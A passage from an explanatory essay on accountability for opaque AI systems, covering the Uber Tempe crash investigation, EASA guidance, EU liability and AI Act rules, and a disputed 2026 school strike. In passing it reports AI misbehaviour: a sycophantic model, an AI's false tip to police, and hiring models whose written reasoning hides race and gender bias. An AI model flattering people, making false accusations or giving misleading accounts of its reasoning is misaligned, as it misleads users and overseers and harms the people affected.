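which comes to £60,000. The calculation contains neither a failure rate nor a cause, so it holds even for a fault that nobody has imagined. No number of clean trials gives a guarantee like that. But it depends on somebody noticing. Anthropic took 72 days to discover Claude's false tip to the police, and with the same delay the company could lose £1.44 million.

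It also helps if people can undo the action. The company may recover a payment to the wrong supplier, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days by restoring the old one. Nobody can take back a leaked passport number, so it makes sense to require human approval for actions that can't be undone, even when an agent handles routine payments alone.

Another precaution is to keep opaque models out of the most dangerous jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that safety-critical fields mostly use simpler models, partly because models that are harder to understand are hard to test under all conditions. Their example is a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed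 antibiotics, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors who had already recognised the illness.

Human approval is the most common safeguard, but it often provides less protection than it seems to. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that wait for a person's approval from systems that keep running while a person watches and can intervene. In both cases, the person may not understand the system well enough, may defer to it too readily, or may be too slow to intervene, as any human would be in high-frequency trading. A second machine in the person's place wouldn't get tired or distracted, but Wood and Rebera argue that it would also lack a person's understanding of the situation.

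Stopping the system also has to leave things in a safe state. Switching off the payments agent does little harm, because the invoices can wait until morning. But if a car's software is switched off at 45 miles an hour, a driver who may be looking at a phone has to take over.

### The records of a fatal crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software classified each object, the path the software predicted for that object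 and the car's planned movements. Uber gave investigators these data and a playback of the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
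| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins to slow gradually and sounds an alert |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but failed to predict where she was going, because it discarded earlier positions every time it reclassified an object. After each change it had only one position, which does not show direction, so it relied on how that type of object usually moves. It predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would move along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary.

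At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away and travelling at 44.8 miles an hour. The software had to build up gradually to its maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, but the car would still have needed only about 140 feet to stop.

Other faults were in the design. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so its engineers added the one-second delay, during which the operator received no warning. If the software then calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it did not brake hard even to lessen the impact. The operator was supposed to intervene. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking without fully replacing it.

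The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been glancing at her phone throughout the trip, and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. But the agency also found that Uber had supervised its operators badly and had done little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

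The timeline does not explain why the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, but most of the repairs can be made without knowing why. Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and so that it brakes even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking. These changes also protect pedestrians whom the software misclassifies for other reasons.

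Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have recognised Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the engineers already knew the case, and a good result on it does not show how the car would handle the next unusual one.

### Do today's AI systems keep such records?

AI companies often keep a fuller record of an agent's actions than Uber's car produced. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for misbehaviour. But the NTSB could check the car's classifications against video of the road, while an investigator who reads a chatbot's reasoning has only the model's account of why it acted, which may be wrong. A record comparable to Uber's would therefore have to include enough to reproduce the failure: the exact version of the model, its instructions, everything it received from other programs,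 and the random choices made during the run. A hospital that uses a model over the internet may have a record of only the question and the answer.

Access differs even more than content. METR needs Anthropic's consent to investigate, but the NTSB does not need a company's permission. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and American law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. However, the NTSB covers only transport, so it cannot investigate a chatbot's false tip or a missed tumour.

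Aviation also has the most developed ideas about what to require before an opaque system goes into service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published them in 2024 in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which applies to systems that assist people or work alongside them. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and give evidence that the network handles cases it was not trained on. The guidance applies only to networks that stop learning before approval, which prevents an update from replacing the system EASA assessed without anyone noticing.

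EASA accepts that an applicant may be unable to open the black box far enough, and asks for other protection against the remaining risk. For example, if a network finds the runway in camera images, a conventional program could compare its answer with the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, and return control to the pilots if the two disagree by more than a few metres. This works without a diagnosis, as long as the two sources do not fail together. The requirement to define the operating conditions is harder to satisfy because developers may not foresee which conditions matter, just as nobody would have thought to list red nets for the supermarket till.

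### Compensation without proof of the cause

In 1863 an English court heard the case of a man named Byrne, who was hit by a barrel that fell from an upper window of a flour merchant's shop as he walked past. He could not show what anyone in the shop had done wrong. The court decided that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so it was up to the merchant to prove otherwise. Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It generally applies when that kind of accident rarely happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

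The rule suits absurd failures by an AI system, such as a robot lawnmower leaving the garden and driving into a pram, much better than ordinary errors. If even the most careful developer's program misreads one scan in a hundred, a misread scan is hardly evidence of carelessness. A victim would have to show what the developer should have done differently, which may require the diagnosis that nobody can provide.

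Product liability avoids this difficulty because the victim must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends this liability to software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, taking into account any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold.

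The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps when the error cannot be diagnosed. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, which would probably cover the lawnmower. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link as well.

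The most important rule for opaque systems applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The victim then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Courts decide case by case what counts as too complex, according to DataGuidance. Under the directive's preamble, victims need not explain which features of an AI system make proof so hard. The company can try to rebut any presumption.

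Presuming causation when it is "likely" can produce odd results. Suppose 100 patients a year suffer a certain complication, and the number rises to 275 after a defective software update. If nothing else has changed, the update caused 175 of the 275 cases, or 64%, but nobody can tell which. A court that takes "likely" to mean more than half could compensate all 275 patients, including the 100 who would have fallen ill anyway. If the number had risen only to 150, the probability that the update caused any given patient's complication would be 33%, and none would benefit from the presumption, although the update had harmed 50 people.

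Companies can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer might use this defence for a shortcut hidden among billions of weights. The victim could reply that a test on suitable pictures would have revealed the shortcut, so it was discoverable even if nobody thought of looking. Courts will have to decide how much searching the law requires. Member states may remove the defence for all products if their existing law already does so, or for particular kinds of product if they can justify it.

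The directive covers death, injury, psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover losing out on a job, so it offers no compensation to an applicant rejected by a biased model. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Companies remain liable for defects in software updates under their control. According to DataGuidance, a system that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly placed on the market when it changes, so some older products may come under the new rules.

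### Records and explanations under the EU AI Act

A company has to disclose only evidence that it has, so it might be tempted to keep no logs. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on the development and use of AI, requires automatic event logging in systems it classes as high-risk, including many that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The companies that supply and use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough for the false police tip. If a system lacks a logging function that the law requires, the preamble to the liability directive also treats that as a reason to presume a defect.

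The law requires suppliers to report a serious incident without waiting for a diagnosis, once they have established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They usually have 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if somebody has died. They must then investigate, and until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

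People significantly affected by a decision can also demand an explanation of the system's role in it and the main reasons for the outcome. This resembles what Zerilli and colleagues expect of a judge. Such an explanation may help an applicant who was turned down because of a wrong date on her form, but it would help less if a model rejected her because of her name. In the hiring experiments, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer could pass it on in good faith and still mislead her.

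These rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements, including logging, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. On that timetable, the new liability rules start about a year before the logging requirement, even though the logs would make those liability rules easier to use.

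### The strike on a school in Minab

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, where errors can be the hardest to undo. During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

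The cause is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

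These accounts can all be true. If somebody had listed the school as a military site years earlier, the software might have processed the entry as designed, a person might have approved the strike, and the children would still have died because nobody checked whether the entry was out of date. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each for an hour would take about 42 people working around the clock, though the military may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

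To settle the matter, investigators would need to know what information Maven had about the building, what it displayed, who saw the warnings and how long anyone spent on the decision. They could gather most of this without understanding a neural network, and the NTSB used the same kind of record to reconstruct the crash in Tempe. Outsiders obtained the Tempe record and published what they found, but the record of the Minab strike is held by the military that carried it out. The head of the company that made the model does not know whether Claude made an error.
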